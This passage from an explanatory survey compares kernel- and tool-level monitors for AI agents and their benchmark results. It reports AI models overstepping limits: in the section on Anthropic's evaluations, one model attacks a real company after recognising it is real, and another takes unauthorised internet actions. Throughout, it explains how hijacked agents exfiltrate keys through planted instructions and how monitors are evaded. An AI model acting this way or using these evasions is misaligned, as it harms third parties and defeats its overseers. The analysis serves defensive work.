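ActPlane decides on each operation as it arrives. Tether, which Sistla and colleagues developed mainly at Google DeepMind and Google, decides on a whole command after trying it out. It collects its evidence with strace instead of eBPF, but the evidence is the same kind and has the same limits. A command goes through these steps:

1. The agent proposes a shell command. Tether starts it over a temporary file layer, so it can read the real files but its changes go into the layer.
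2. strace records the system calls of the command and the processes it starts.
3. If the command sends a web request, a local proxy holds it. Tether works out from the calls so far what the request might contain, and the proxy forwards or drops it according to the policy.
4. Tether translates the calls into abstract actions. There are eleven kinds, including `read`, `write`, `copy` and `uploadNet`, which stands for sending a file to a network address.
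5. The policy engine checks the actions in order. If it allows them all, Tether commits the changes to the real files. Otherwise it discards the layer.

Discarding the layer undoes file changes, but nothing can recall a request the proxy has already forwarded, so the proxy needs a verdict before the command finishes.

Checking each request as it leaves also closes a gap in rules on `connect`. A process could connect to a server, pass the check, and only then read the key file. Tether's proxy holds the request itself, and by then the trace already includes the read.

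The translation in step 4 depends on what a process read before it wrote. If the process read no files, writing to a file counts as `write`. If it read one, the same call counts as `copy`, and if it read several, the call counts as `concatenate`. Output to the terminal counts as a `read` of every file the process opened for reading, because the harness passes that output to the model.

Tether keeps its memory in three parts:

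`S = ⟨T, P, σ⟩`

`T` is the context taint, the label of everything the agent has taken in so far. `P` is its privilege, either ordinary user or administrator. `σ` is the sensitivity map, which gives the label of each file and network endpoint.

Tether's labels are ordered from lowest to highest, for example Public, Internal, Sensitive and Secret. The symbol `⊔` stands for the higher of two labels, so Public `⊔` Sensitive is Sensitive. Three of the actions change the state as follows.

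| Action | Update |
|---|---|
| `read(r)` | `T` becomes `T ⊔ σ(r)` |
| `write(r)` | `σ(r)` becomes `σ(r) ⊔ T` |
| `copy(a, b)` | `σ(b)` becomes `σ(a) ⊔ loc(b)` |

Here `loc(b)` is a label that the policy can give to the folder containing `b`. An upload doesn't change the state, but the policy can check both `T` and the file's label before allowing the upload.

Distinguishing `read` from `copy` keeps labels from spreading further than necessary. If the agent prints a secret file on the terminal, the secret enters the model's context and may influence anything the agent writes later, so `T` rises. If the agent copies the file with `cp`, the model receives none of the text, so only the copy's label changes.

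The rule for `copy` also replaces the destination's old label, so copying a public file over a sensitive one makes the destination public. This is correct because the sensitive text is gone. ActPlane's permanent labels would still mark that file. But Tether's update rules never lower `T`, since a monitor can't detect what a model has stopped using.

### The same upload, allowed and then refused

Sistla and colleagues explain the design with a small example. A company keeps its server inventory in `data/servers.csv`, which is labeled Sensitive. The agent may read the inventory for local checks and may send a status report, `scratch/report.txt`, to GitHub. The report is initially labeled Public, and the policy allows only public files to be uploaded.

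| Step | What the agent does | Inferred action | Label of the report | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Uploads the report | `uploadNet` | Public | Allowed |
| 2 | Copies the inventory over the report | `copy` | Becomes Sensitive | Allowed |
| 3 | Uploads the report again | `uploadNet` | Sensitive | Refused |

The agent types exactly the same command in steps 1 and 3, and Tether infers the same action. A rule applied to one event at a time would have to treat the two steps alike. Tether can distinguish them because step 2 changed the sensitivity map.

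The same rule covers longer chains of copies. If the agent first copies the inventory to `scratch/tmp.csv` and then copies that file over the report, each copy passes the label on, so Tether still refuses the upload. If the agent copies a public template to another file and uploads that, Tether allows it.

A log of past events handles such chains less well. Sistla and colleagues compare Tether with Dogwood, a policy language from Amazon that matches patterns in an agent's recent history. A Dogwood rule can recognise an upload that follows a copy of the inventory, but two copies in a row need a second pattern, and three need a third. With *m* kinds of copying action and chains of up to *k* copies, the number of patterns is

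`m + m² + … + mᵏ`

Covering three kinds of action and chains of up to four copies takes 120 patterns, and a chain with a fifth copy evades them all. A broader rule could forbid uploading any file written after the agent read the inventory. It would catch chains of every length but also block the harmless template from being uploaded.

### What happened between the read and the write

Tether's inferences are deliberately pessimistic, an approach called over-approximation. If a process reads file A and then writes file B, Tether assumes that the process moved data from A to B.

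System calls don't provide enough information for more exact tracking. Suppose one program reads the server inventory, counts the entries and writes "backup complete" to a log. Another reads the same inventory, compresses it and writes the result to the log. Both programs open the same files, read the same number of bytes and may write the same number. They differ in how they process the data in their own memory between reading and writing, and that processing needs no system calls.

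Looking inside the process would often help, but no method works in every case. To determine whether a program's output depends on a particular input, a monitor would have to account for everything the program might do. Sistla and colleagues note that recovering exact flows from system calls is generally undecidable, meaning that no procedure can always give the right answer. A monitor must therefore sometimes be wrong, and Tether's designers chose to raise false alarms rather than let tracked data escape.

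Data can also leave without being written into another file's contents. For example, a program could read a password and create a file whose name contains it. So when a process creates a file, Tether applies the labels of everything that process has read to the new file's name and other attributes.

Because it over-approximates, Tether would treat every file that `publish.py` has read as uploaded, including the key. The script may use the key only to sign the request, but a monitor has to treat the key itself as sent. If the key is labeled Secret and the policy keeps secret data on the machine, Tether blocks the employee from publishing the staff website.

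The administrator can lower the key's label or approve the provider's host as a destination. Either change lets the employee publish but also lets the hijacked upload through. ActPlane's invented key rule has the same weakness because it exempts the host that both uploads use.

Pessimistic tracking protects data only when it moves by routes the monitor recognises. Linux has many ways to copy a file, from ordinary programs such as `cp` to calls that move data inside the kernel without passing it through a process. To look for missed routes, Sistla and colleagues generated random chains of file operations, carried out each step by a randomly chosen method, and compared Tether's labels with those each chain should have produced.

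The policy engine is written in Lean 4, a language for writing programs and machine-checked proofs about them. One proof shows that no sequence of allowed actions, however long, sends data labelled Secret off the machine. The proof takes the abstract actions as given, so it can't rule out a mistake in translating system calls into those actions. If the translation missed a copy, the secret could leave the machine even though the proof is correct.

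The proof also depends on the initial labels. Tether labels known secret files by matching their paths, and the policy in the team's experiments treats every other file as Public. A password saved in `shopping-list.txt` would start as Public, and every rule would treat it that way.

### How labels pile up

Assumptions that are harmless for one command can cause problems over a long session. For example, an ActPlane policy might label `.env` and forbid processes with that label from connecting to the network. If the harness opens the file with its built-in reading tool, the harness process gains the label, and every program it starts afterwards inherits it. Any file those programs write also gains the label, as does any program that later reads one of those files. A single shared log can therefore spread the label to programs unrelated to `.env`.

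The rule may stop the agent even earlier. A harness usually sends each request to its model over the network, and once the harness carries the label, it can't open a new connection to the model. The rule therefore needs an exception for the model provider, but that exception allows the contents of `.env` to go to the provider, which the original sentence forbids.

This accumulation is known as over-tainting. Eventually so many objects carry a label that the rule blocks most ordinary work, and the administrator is tempted to remove it. Zheng and colleagues suggest starting a fresh subprocess without the old labels. This is hard to reconcile with the principle that child processes inherit their parent's labels, and it seems safe only if the labelled data hasn't influenced the parent process. ActPlane's language also has commands for removing labels, but none of the 607 translated policies used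 them. The researchers attribute this to their data having no long sessions, so it is still unclear how well either remedy works in practice.

Tether postpones the problem by keeping `copy` separate from `read`, but an agent that debugs a program will eventually print something sensitive. `T` then rises and stays high. Under the policy in the team's experiments, the agent can no longer send data to outside hosts, even to request a weather forecast.

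### Where data may go and why it went

A rule based on labels can allow or block the movement of data from one place to another. It can keep the server inventory off GitHub regardless of which program carries it or why the agent wants to send it. This is enough to protect data that should never leave, without anyone having to judge intent.

The website pages are supposed to leave, and in both versions of the upload they carry the same labels to the same host.

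Labels can also record whether data comes from a trustworthy source, which seems more promising against a planted instruction. Tether supports a second scale with the values Trusted and Untrusted. An administrator could mark the README as Untrusted and forbid the agent from changing the settings file after reading untrusted text. In the hijacked version, the agent reads the README, its context becomes Untrusted, and Tether refuses the edit that would add the stranger's account name.

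In the requested version, the agent reads the README and edits the same settings file, so Tether refuses that edit too. The label records that the README may have influenced the edit, which is true in both cases. In the requested version, the employee wants that influence because the README contains the publishing steps.

Such a rule works better where ordinary tasks don't need the operation. The policy in Tether's experiments stops an agent from gaining administrator rights once it has read untrusted text. Few people need an agent to do that on the advice of a web page, so the rule can block the attempt whatever the agent's reason.

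### Holding an effect until later

A monitor that must decide immediately can use only the evidence available at that moment. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that can defer an effect as well as release or refuse it. When it defers an effect, it holds it back while the agent continues as if the effect had happened.

The paper's main example involves a pre-commit hook, a script that Git runs before each commit and that is unrelated to kernel hooks. An agent setting up a project reads an outside guide with instructions to install such a script. Many legitimate guides include the same step, so blocking the write would disrupt ordinary work, but allowing it could leave a malicious script in the project. The harmless and malicious cases look the same when the agent writes the file.

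Kairos defers the write. The agent can use the new script, but the user's real folder remains unchanged. When the agent then makes a commit, Git runs the script, which tries to send the user's private key to an outside server. The policy refuses that request. Kairos treats the refusal as new evidence about the deferred write and discards the script.

Kairos runs the agent in a small virtual machine instead of using eBPF, and checks file operations and web requests as they cross the machine's boundary. A proxy there decrypts the web requests so that they can be read. How Kairos holds an effect depends on the kind of effect.

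| Effect | How Kairos holds it |
|---|---|
| Writing or deleting a file | It applies the change to a copy that only the agent uses |
| A request that changes something elsewhere, such as an upload | It keeps the request and gives the agent a stand-in reply |
| A request for information, such as a web page | It can't hold the request, because the agent needs the real answer, so it decides at once |

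Everything the agent does after a deferred effect may depend on it, so Kairos groups the later effects with the original and commits or abandons them together, like a database transaction. It must do one or the other when a deferred effect is about to reach the outside world or when the task ends. The prototype can keep only one group open at a time, so it must also commit or abandon the first group when a second effect needs to be deferred.

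Kairos can't roll back the agent's own context in this way because it treats the agent as a closed box. If Kairos discards a file, the model may still act as if the file exists. Kairos therefore sends the agent a notice that lists what it withheld and includes an instruction to continue with the rest of the task.

Tether also stages changes, but it accepts or rejects them at the end of each command. In the pre-commit example, it would have to accept or reject the script before the commit ran. Kairos can postpone that decision across several commands. Earlier theoretical work showed that a monitor able to suppress an action and release it later can enforce strictly more rules than Schneider's monitors.

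Kairos checks whether a rule forbids the effect, whether the values that determine it came from a trusted source, and whether its data may go to that destination. It can't follow data through the agent's programs or model, so it compares text. If the employee's request contains an account name, that name counts as trusted when it appears in a later upload. This avoids much of the buildup that permanent labels cause. But the comparison fails if the agent encodes a password before sending it, and an attacker's value passes if it happens to match a trusted one.

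If the policy neither forbids nor approves an effect, it defers the decision to what Hempel and colleagues call an oracle, which can be a person or a separate language model. The oracle decides only these deferred effects and can't override a refusal by the policy.

Hempel and colleagues measured what deferral contributes on AgentDojo, a collection of 97 simulated office, banking and travel tasks with 629 prompt-injection cases. With GPT-4.1 as both agent and oracle, attacks succeeded in 2.7% of cases, against 47.0% with no defence, and the agent completed 85.1% of the tasks when there was no attack. When the researchers made the monitor refuse everything it would otherwise have deferred, the attack rate barely changed but task completion fell to 42.7%, so deferral and the oracle together roughly doubled the number of these tasks the agent completed.

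Those tests ran without the virtual machine. AgentDojo simulates its tools, so the researchers converted each tool call directly into an event, which gave the monitor the tool's name and arguments. At the real boundary, the monitor would have only file operations and requests. Deferral is meant for attacks whose steps are each legitimate, and none of the tested attacks was of that kind. The pre-commit example therefore only illustrates the idea, and the tests provide little evidence of how often deferral works.

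Waiting also lowers task success, especially when a task continues past several held effects. In a second collection with more open-ended tasks, those that continued past one held effect kept 90% of their usual success rate under attack, while those that continued past two or more kept 62%. Releasing an effect doesn't make its values trusted, so Kairos may have to defer an effect each time the agent uses the same account name.

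For the website, Kairos could hold the upload and identify the account name as text from the README. That evidence might be enough to make a person check the account. But the upload is the last step of the task, so waiting longer would produce no new evidence. The oracle still couldn't tell the two `staffsite-2` sessions apart, because it would receive the same data for both.

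## What kernel enforcement reliably catches, and what it misses

The two `staffsite-2` sessions are a hard case, but many useful rules simply forbid an operation, whatever the reason for it. Kernel enforcement is most reliable for these rules. For example, a company may decide that no agent should ever change the list of users with administrator rights.

### Conditions for a reliable rule

An administrator can expect a kernel rule to work reliably if four conditions hold:

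1. The recorded fields, together with any stored state, contain everything needed to decide the rule.
2. A hook covers every operation that could break the rule.
3. Someone outside the agent's control has fixed the rule, and the agent can't change it.
4. No legitimate task needs the forbidden operation.

Two rules from the running example each fail one of these conditions. A ban on opening the key file would block publishing, and a rule about the publishing account needs a name that isn't in the arguments to `connect`.

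A rule that forbids something people need still stops attacks, but it also interrupts work, so an administrator will probably add an exception eventually. An attacker who controls the agent can then use that exception.

Zheng and colleagues define ActPlane's guarantee in similar terms. ActPlane checks every event that reaches one of its hooks, and rules that the agent adds can't weaken the ones it inherited. The guarantee doesn't cover file contents, side channels (indirect leaks, such as through timing), a compromised kernel or an attacker with the privilege to load eBPF programs. The researchers don't count ActPlane's compiler among the parts that must be correct, because they expect its bugs to weaken only the agent's own rules. That seems optimistic, since the compiler also translates the company's rules before the agent starts.

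### Applying the conditions to common rules

Six kinds of rule are common in policies for agents. An eBPF program can check each one by looking at a single operation, so their reliability depends mostly on hook coverage and on what legitimate tasks require.

| Rule | Operation that breaks it | Legitimate work that may need it |
|---|---|---|
| Don't change protected system files | Writing, creating, renaming or deleting a listed file | Installing software that adds a user account |
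| Don't run forbidden programs | `execve` with a listed program | Debugging, if the list includes debugging tools |
| Don't contact unlisted addresses | `connect` to any other address | Downloading a package from a new host |
| Don't gain administrator rights | Starting `sudo`, or a call that changes the process's user | Installing system software |
| Don't create scheduled jobs | Writing to the scheduler's files | Setting up a nightly backup |
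| Don't read or add login keys | Opening a private key, or writing to the list of accepted keys | Sending code to a server over SSH |

**Protected files** are the clearest case. The policy that Sistla and colleagues wrote for Tether's experiments protects the list of user accounts, the file that grants administrator rights, the scheduler's files and the folder of installed programs. This policy still needs exceptions. An administrator can name protected files that a particular task has to edit, and the agent may edit them only while it hasn't read anything sensitive or untrusted. A similar exception for installers depends on both the program that writes the file and the program that started it.

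**Forbidden programs** are harder to list for an agent than for a server. Ghimire and colleagues, who tested their monitor on containers, suggest blocking shells and similar programs to stop a reverse shell, in which a hijacked machine connects to an attacker and accepts typed commands. A container that only serves web pages may never need a shell, but a coding agent uses one for almost everything, so its administrator can ban only more specialised programs. Different programs can also do the same job, so banning one is better at preventing mistakes than at stopping an attacker.

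The same test produced a small example of the fourth condition. One rule covered `ptrace`, a system call that lets one process inspect and control another. The rule blocked an attempt to gain extra privileges, but it also blocked a harmless diagnostic script, because diagnostic tools use `ptrace` too. This was the only false alarm in the test, and Ghimire and colleagues removed it by adjusting the policy. They attribute the absence of others to the fact that the rules matched none of the other harmless activity they ran. The test covered only a handful of attacks, so it is weak evidence of how the rules would perform on a busy machine.

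Blocking **unlisted addresses** works well when the agent's destinations are known in advance. The website agent needs to reach only its storage provider and its model provider. An agent that builds software may have to fetch packages from hosts that nobody thought to list.

**Administrator rights** are easier to withhold because most tasks don't need them. Tether's policy denies them once the agent has read anything labelled Untrusted, Sensitive or Secret.

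**Scheduled jobs** run outside the agent's process tree, because the scheduler starts them later from its own process, which doesn't descend from the harness. A rule limited to that tree won't apply when the job runs, so it has to stop the agent from writing the schedule. Linux has more than one scheduler, and the administrator has to list the files that each one uses.

**Login keys** involve two files, the private key that proves who is logging in and the server's list of the keys it accepts. Adding a key to that list gives its holder lasting access to the machine. Few agent tasks require this, so a ban on writing to the list meets all four conditions if the hooks cover every way of changing it.

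Reading the private key is different, because Git may open it to send code to a server. One solution is to keep the key in a separate program, started outside the agent's process tree, that signs login requests without revealing the key. The kernel can then block the agent from opening the key file. This prevents the agent from copying the key, but a hijacked agent could still ask for signatures and use them to log in.

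### ActPlane on 190 coding sequences

Most of these rules sound dependable, but someone still has to write them correctly and an agent has to work under them. Zheng and colleagues tested both, using 38 of their 607 enforceable policies, from 15 repositories. One event is enough to decide 20 of them, and the other 18 depend on earlier events.

For each of the 38 policies, a Codex agent running GPT-5.5 produced five realistic sequences of coding work. Two came close to breaking the policy but complied, and three broke it. In one of these three, the tool call itself carried out the forbidden operation. In the other two, the operation happened in a child process or behind a harmless-looking command. This gave 76 compliant sequences and 114 violations in total.

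The researchers replayed each sequence and let an agent running a smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, continue for up to five more steps. The same model also judged the outcomes. An outcome counted as correct if a compliant sequence ran without interference, or if the enforcement made the agent aware of a violation so that it could try to comply.

Zheng and colleagues compared ActPlane with three checks at the tool-call level: a prompt filter, which uses a model to allow or block each call; a pattern matcher, which compares calls with fixed patterns; and FIDES, which tracks labels on data as it passes between calls. They also tested ActPlane without the messages that explain its refusals.

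| System | Violations handled correctly, of 114 | Compliant sequences left alone, of 76 | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt filter | 44 | 48 | 48.4% |
| Pattern matcher | 38 | 48 | 45.3% |
| FIDES | 41 | 52 | 48.9% |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 | 75 | 53.7% |
| ActPlane | 86 | 58 | 75.8% |

A monitor that never intervened would have been correct in 40% of cases, because 76 of the 190 sequences were compliant. The tool-level checks did only slightly better. All the systems performed similarly when the tool call itself broke the rule. ActPlane's lead came from effects inside child processes, where the tool-level checks had little or nothing to examine. Zheng and colleagues built the test to include many such cases, so the size of the lead depends partly on that choice. A project whose agents rarely break rules indirectly would see less benefit.

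ActPlane detected 77.2% of the violations, while the tool-level checks detected 34% to 40%. Without explanations, ActPlane still detected 75.4%, but the agent complied after fewer than a third of those detections, compared with nearly all when explanations were included. Most of the difference between 27 and 86 therefore came from how the agent responded after the kernel detected a violation.

The 75.8% figure is a poor measure of protection against an attacker. A violation could count as correctly handled even if it only triggered a notification after the operation had finished. The agent in the test was also willing to correct itself, while an agent following an attacker's instructions may ignore the explanation.

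ActPlane interfered with 18 of the 76 compliant sequences, 17 times because a rule was too broad. Claude Code had written these rules from the policies and repositories, without access to the test sequences. Rules that were too narrow caused some of the missed violations. Only one compliant sequence failed when ActPlane gave no explanations, perhaps because an unnecessary warning does no harm if the agent never receives it.

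Better rules could help. Zheng and colleagues showed the rule-writing agent the evidence from the 28 missed violations and let it revise the rules once. ActPlane then handled 26 of the 28 correctly. But the researchers reran only the missed violations, so they don't know whether the revised rules would cause more false alarms. They also tested the revised rules on cases the agent had already seen.

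The systems ranked in the same order when the researchers used DeepSeek-Pro V4 instead of Qwen, and ActPlane scored 77.4%. Human reviewers agreed with all 50 judgements in a random sample and with all those the model had flagged as doubtful. This suggests the judge is reliable, though a sample of 50 could miss an error rate of a few percent.

A smaller test used the 21 complete coding tasks from OctoBench for which ActPlane could enforce something in the user's request. ActPlane raised scores by 9.9 points for following the request, 9.7 for implementation and testing, and only 2.8 for complying with rules. ActPlane seems to have helped at least as much by keeping the agent on task as by stopping it from breaking rules, though 21 tasks are too few to be sure.

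### OpenAgentSafety: enforcing a model's judgement

OpenAgentSafety, a set of 361 simulated office and personal-assistant tasks, deals more directly with harm than most coding policies do. Each task tells an agent to do something with a harmful side effect, such as leaking passwords, wiping a system's configuration or altering financial records. A separate program inspects the result.

Zheng and colleagues ran every task with and without ActPlane. Without it, the agent produced an unsafe outcome in 106 tasks.

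| | Unsafe without ActPlane | Already safe without ActPlane |
|---|---|---|
| ActPlane intervened | 78 | About 40 |
| ActPlane did not intervene | 28 | About 215 |
| Total | 106 | 255 |

ActPlane stopped 74% of the unsafe outcomes. It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that were already safe, usually because a rule matched a harmless operation that resembled the forbidden one. About a third of its interventions were in safe tasks. In ordinary work, harmful requests are much rarer than in this collection, so most interventions would probably be unnecessary.

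A Codex agent running GPT-5.5 wrote the rules before each task. It read the task's description and looked for file paths, commands and likely targets of harm, including credentials, scheduled jobs, SSH keys, user accounts and outgoing network traffic. It produced rules for 303 tasks and found nothing concrete to forbid in the other 58. It had no access to the scoring program or to earlier runs, which makes the test fairer.

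The kernel enforced GPT-5.5's judgement about what would be harmful, so the 74% measures the model and the kernel together. Zheng and colleagues didn't compare ActPlane with the simpler option of letting the same model refuse suspicious tasks, so it's unclear how much the kernel added.

This approach also needs a request that reveals the harm. "Publish the website" would give the model no reason to forbid the hijacked upload.

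ActPlane missed 28 unsafe outcomes, and the researchers don't break that number down. Some were harmful messages or changes inside services, which its hooks don't cover. In others, the agent wrote harmful text to a file, and detecting that requires reading the text.

### Tether's 344 attacks

Sistla and colleagues tested Tether on recorded runs from two collections of programming and system-administration tasks, MonitoringBenchHonest (88 main tasks) and LinuxArena (more than 340). The agent had only its ordinary work in harmless runs, and in attack runs it also had instructions to pursue a harmful side task.

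| Collection | Attacks blocked | Harmless runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | 199 of 199 | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
| LinuxArena | 145 of 145 | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |
| Total | 344 of 344 | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |

Tether blocked every attack in the test, including some that a model-based judge missed. It used the same 24 rules for every task. The researchers adjusted only the labels and the lists of permitted or protected files and hosts, using the description of the main task and no information about the side task.

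The false alarms had three causes:

| Cause | Runs |
|---|---|
| The agent edited a protected file, which the task hadn't requested | 50 |
| The agent read a secret or sensitive file | 17 |
| The agent contacted a host that the task hadn't declared | 7 |

Sistla and colleagues argue that Tether was right to flag the unrequested edits and undeclared hosts, and suggest that a later version could ask the user instead of refusing. If those 57 cases are not counted as false alarms, the false-alarm rate falls to about 1.1%. But some of the edits were part of installing ordinary software packages. A user who had asked for a working program would have to answer a question about a system file, and might not know how.

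The 17 reads are a different problem, because they come from the limits of system calls, as in the earlier `grep -r` example.

### What "in scope" leaves out

The 344 attacks are only part of the two collections. To replay the recorded runs, the researchers had to rebuild each task's environment. They left out runs that depended on services they couldn't imitate and runs they couldn't replay from start to finish, such as those where the attack took effect only when the test software did something after the agent had finished.

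They selected the remaining runs in which every action took place in the foreground and Tether could trace it and describe it with its abstract actions. This excluded runs with background processes or database operations, whose effects Tether doesn't yet model, and the semantic attacks described earlier, such as a harmful edit to a permitted file.

The perfect score therefore shows what Tether can do when it observes all the relevant operations and the policy has a rule for them, not what share of all attacks it would stop. The 199 attack runs in MonitoringBenchHonest are also less varied than their number suggests, because they attempt only four harmful side tasks, compared with 81 in LinuxArena.

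In a separate analysis, Sistla and colleagues examined how many runs a formal monitor could handle. They found that 28.2% of the runs analysed in MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% in LinuxArena required interpreting content, so no rule about files, processes or hosts could settle them.

Tether's stricter policy, which forbids background processes and database connections, could intercept a further 36.3% of the runs in MonitoringBenchHonest and 71.5% in LinuxArena. The researchers don't report how many harmless runs the policy would interrupt. They also don't make clear which runs the percentages are based on, so the percentages can't be used to convert the 344 into an overall detection rate.

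Another reason for caution is that the researchers developed the policy on the same two benchmarks they used to score it. A language model proposed a version, and the researchers ran it on recorded runs from the benchmarks to find rules that needed improvement. They repeated this until the policy met its safety requirements without blocking too much harmless work. The 4.7% false-alarm rate may therefore be lower than a new user would experience. A test on tasks not used to develop the policy would give a better estimate.

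A new environment would probably need a similar adjustment period. Sistla and colleagues compare it with SELinux, an older Linux access-control system whose developers needed about five years to produce practical policies.

They also had another model try to defeat Tether. It attempted ten tasks, half to send out protected data and half to change protected files, with up to 15 rounds each. The attacks succeeded 40% of the time against an early version. After the researchers fixed the tracing gaps exposed by these attempts and their automated tests, the success rate fell to zero over three versions. Because the fixes were ordinary code corrections, each permanently closes a specific gap, which is harder to do by rewording a model's instructions. But a separate model discarded every proposed action that fell outside Tether's scope, so this result has the same limits as the 344.

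Tether's results show what system-call evidence can support. An eBPF monitor with the same rules might not match them, because it would have to decide at each operation instead of after a whole command.

### A boundary rule for Anthropic's evaluations

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes failures in which a simple boundary rule might have applied. The company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into real organisations' systems. Three organisations were affected, one of them in four of the runs.

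The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve hidden information. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the machines could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular.

In one exercise, the invented target company's name matched a real company's web address. The model attacked the real company and obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, the model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company whose credentials the model then used. In the third, the model scanned about 9,000 internet targets and broke into one company's application.

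The obvious rule is that no machine in the exercise may connect to an address outside it. The four conditions show what this rule would require.

The address in each `connect` call or packet is enough to apply the rule, provided the administrator has listed the exercise's addresses. A list of names would have been riskier here because an invented company's name also belonged to a real website.

**Hook coverage.** The machines that Claude reached during the exercise also had internet access. A hook on the agent's own machine would record a connection to one of those machines, but not the connections that machine made. The rule would therefore need to cover every machine in the exercise, or a gateway that carries all their traffic. If the machines were containers on one host, eBPF programs in the host's kernel could cover them together. If they were virtual machines, which have their own kernels,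 a traffic control hook on the host could still check their outgoing packets.

These exercises require the model to break into machines, and it may gain administrator rights on them. It could then tamper with any rule loaded on a target machine, so the host or the gateway is a better place for the rule. Even there, the rule depends on the host's own security. Anthropic contrasts its incidents with one at OpenAI, in which models exploited an unknown software flaw to leave an isolated test environment. A network rule can close an open route, but the software enforcing it may still have flaws.

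Anthropic intended these environments to have no internet access, so no legitimate step in the exercise needed an outside address. If the designers had allowed connections to PyPI so the model could install packages, an address-based rule could also have let it publish one.

The rule might not have prevented the break-ins, because Anthropic and Irregular believed that the environment was already isolated. The same misunderstanding could have led someone to leave the rule out, attach it to the wrong machines or list the wrong addresses. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet before the tests and monitoring the logs in real time could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. A boundary rule needs the same kind of check, such as trying to connect to an outside address from every machine before the exercise begins.

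The rule wouldn't require anyone to judge the model's intent, which was difficult in these cases. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and continued. Claude Mythos 5 considered that its target might be real, then returned to the conclusion that it was in a simulation. An internal research model stopped after concluding that its target was real. All three had to connect to an outside address before this reasoning could matter, and the rule would treat those connections alike.

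In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, but it said in a later assessment that its pre-release checks had given no warning of "misalignment of this severity". The case for a boundary rule is the same under either description.

The rule would not suit every security test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after testers deliberately gave it access. Blocking all outside addresses would have made that test impossible. A list of approved addresses could have allowed a narrower test, but only if the testers knew in advance which addresses the model would need.

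## Supplying the task context that the kernel lacks

The employee's request, the README's text and the new account name are all on the computer, in the harness's memory and in its exchanges with the model. Developers have tried four ways of giving this information to whatever decides whether to allow an action.

| Approach | Source of context | What it can judge | Whom it trusts |
|---|---|---|---|
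| Reading model traffic | The text that the harness and the model exchange | Whether the agent's actions fit its task | A second model, which also reads any hostile text in the traffic |
| Checking declared tool calls | The name and arguments of each call | Whether a command or path breaks a written rule | The harness, to report its calls, and the author of the rules |
| Having a model write the policy | The task description, or everything the agent has read | Whatever the finished rules can express | The model that wrote the rules |
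| Asking a model to judge each action | The user's messages and the agent's actions | Whether the request covers the action | The user, and the judge's reading of the user's words |

### Reading the model's traffic

AgentSight, which Zheng and colleagues introduced in August 2025, records two streams of events. It captures the first by attaching uprobes to `SSL_read` and `SSL_write`, the library functions that handle text just after decryption and just before encryption. A user-space program reassembles model replies, which often arrive in fragments. The second stream contains the process, file and network events of the agent and its descendants.

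AgentSight links the two streams with three signals:

1. **Ancestry.** The process that acted descends from the agent.
2. **Time.** The action followed a model reply within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
3. **Arguments.** A file name, web address or command in the reply also appears in a system call.

Suppose the website agent's model replies with the command `python3 publish.py`. The shell starts a moment later with the same command, so all three signals agree. If the script then spends ten seconds preparing images, its upload falls outside the time window, and the storage host's address may not appear in the reply. Ancestry still connects the upload to the shell.

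Together, these signals can show that a command followed from a reply, but not which part of the prompt led the model to write that reply. Zheng and colleagues therefore go too far in claiming that the signals "definitively establish causal relationships" between the model's intentions and the system's operations.

AgentSight leaves that question to a second model. This model receives the linked trace with instructions to act as a security analyst, and returns an explanation and a confidence score. In the injection test described earlier, AgentSight merged the 521 recorded events into 37. The second model gave the trace a high attack score and concluded that the agent's actions didn't fit its stated goal.

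This is only one attack, and it was fairly easy to detect because the stolen file had nothing to do with the task. The researchers report no false-alarm rate, which matters a lot when attacks are rare. The analysis also runs asynchronously, so AgentSight can report an attack but doesn't pause an operation while the second model evaluates it.

The monitoring itself adds little overhead. Across three workflows with Claude Code, AgentSight increased the running time by 2.9% on average, from 0.4% for compiling a project to 4.9% for writing code. Each figure comes from three runs with the monitor and three without. The 4.9% increase is about one second, and the model's response time could easily vary by that much between runs.

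AgentSight's first stream is text, which is only indirect evidence of what drives the agent's model. A model following the README and a model with a hidden aim could both change the account and write "updating the account as the README says". AgentSight's second model also reads the attacker's comment, so the comment could mislead both it and the agent.

### Checking declared tool calls

A check in the harness can use the agent's tool calls without reading the rest of the conversation. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) describes one such experimental tool, Prempti, from the developers of the security monitor Falco. Prempti applies Falco-style rules to tool calls instead of the kernel events that Falco usually checks.

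Before each tool call, a hook in the harness sends the tool's name, its arguments and the agent's working folder to Falco's rule engine. The engine returns allow, deny or ask, where "ask" leaves the decision to the user. The default rules deny access to SSH keys and cloud credentials, and return "ask" for files outside the project. Another rule matches text such as `| bash`, which would send downloaded material straight to a shell. When Prempti denies a call, it sends the agent the reason.

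Prempti needs no administrator rights and also runs on macOS and Windows. Its main limitation is that it receives only the command the agent declares, not the system calls that follow. In CNCF's example, an agent compiles a malicious program and runs it. Prempti receives `gcc main.c -o main` and then `./main`, but nothing about what the program does.

If the storage key is in a protected credentials folder, Prempti stops the website agent from opening it with a file-reading tool, but `publish.py` can still use it to publish the site. But a hijacked agent could get around the rule by writing a script that prints the key.

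A tool-level check can do better than the kernel when the agent edits the settings file, because the new text is an argument of the editing tool. A rule could compare the account name in that text with a list before the file changes.

The check also needs protection from the agent. Prempti keeps custom rules in the user's home folder, where an agent running under the same account can normally write. The agent could run a script that changes those rules without mentioning them in a tool call. A kernel rule against writing to that folder would prevent this.

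Tool-level checks can also keep a history. IO+'s *This action is fine, except after that one* (2026) profiles Kyvvu, a Dutch company whose software runs inside the agent's process and checks each action against what the agent has already done in the task. It might let an agent read customer data and send email, but not send email right after reading the data. The software does not use a model to judge actions.

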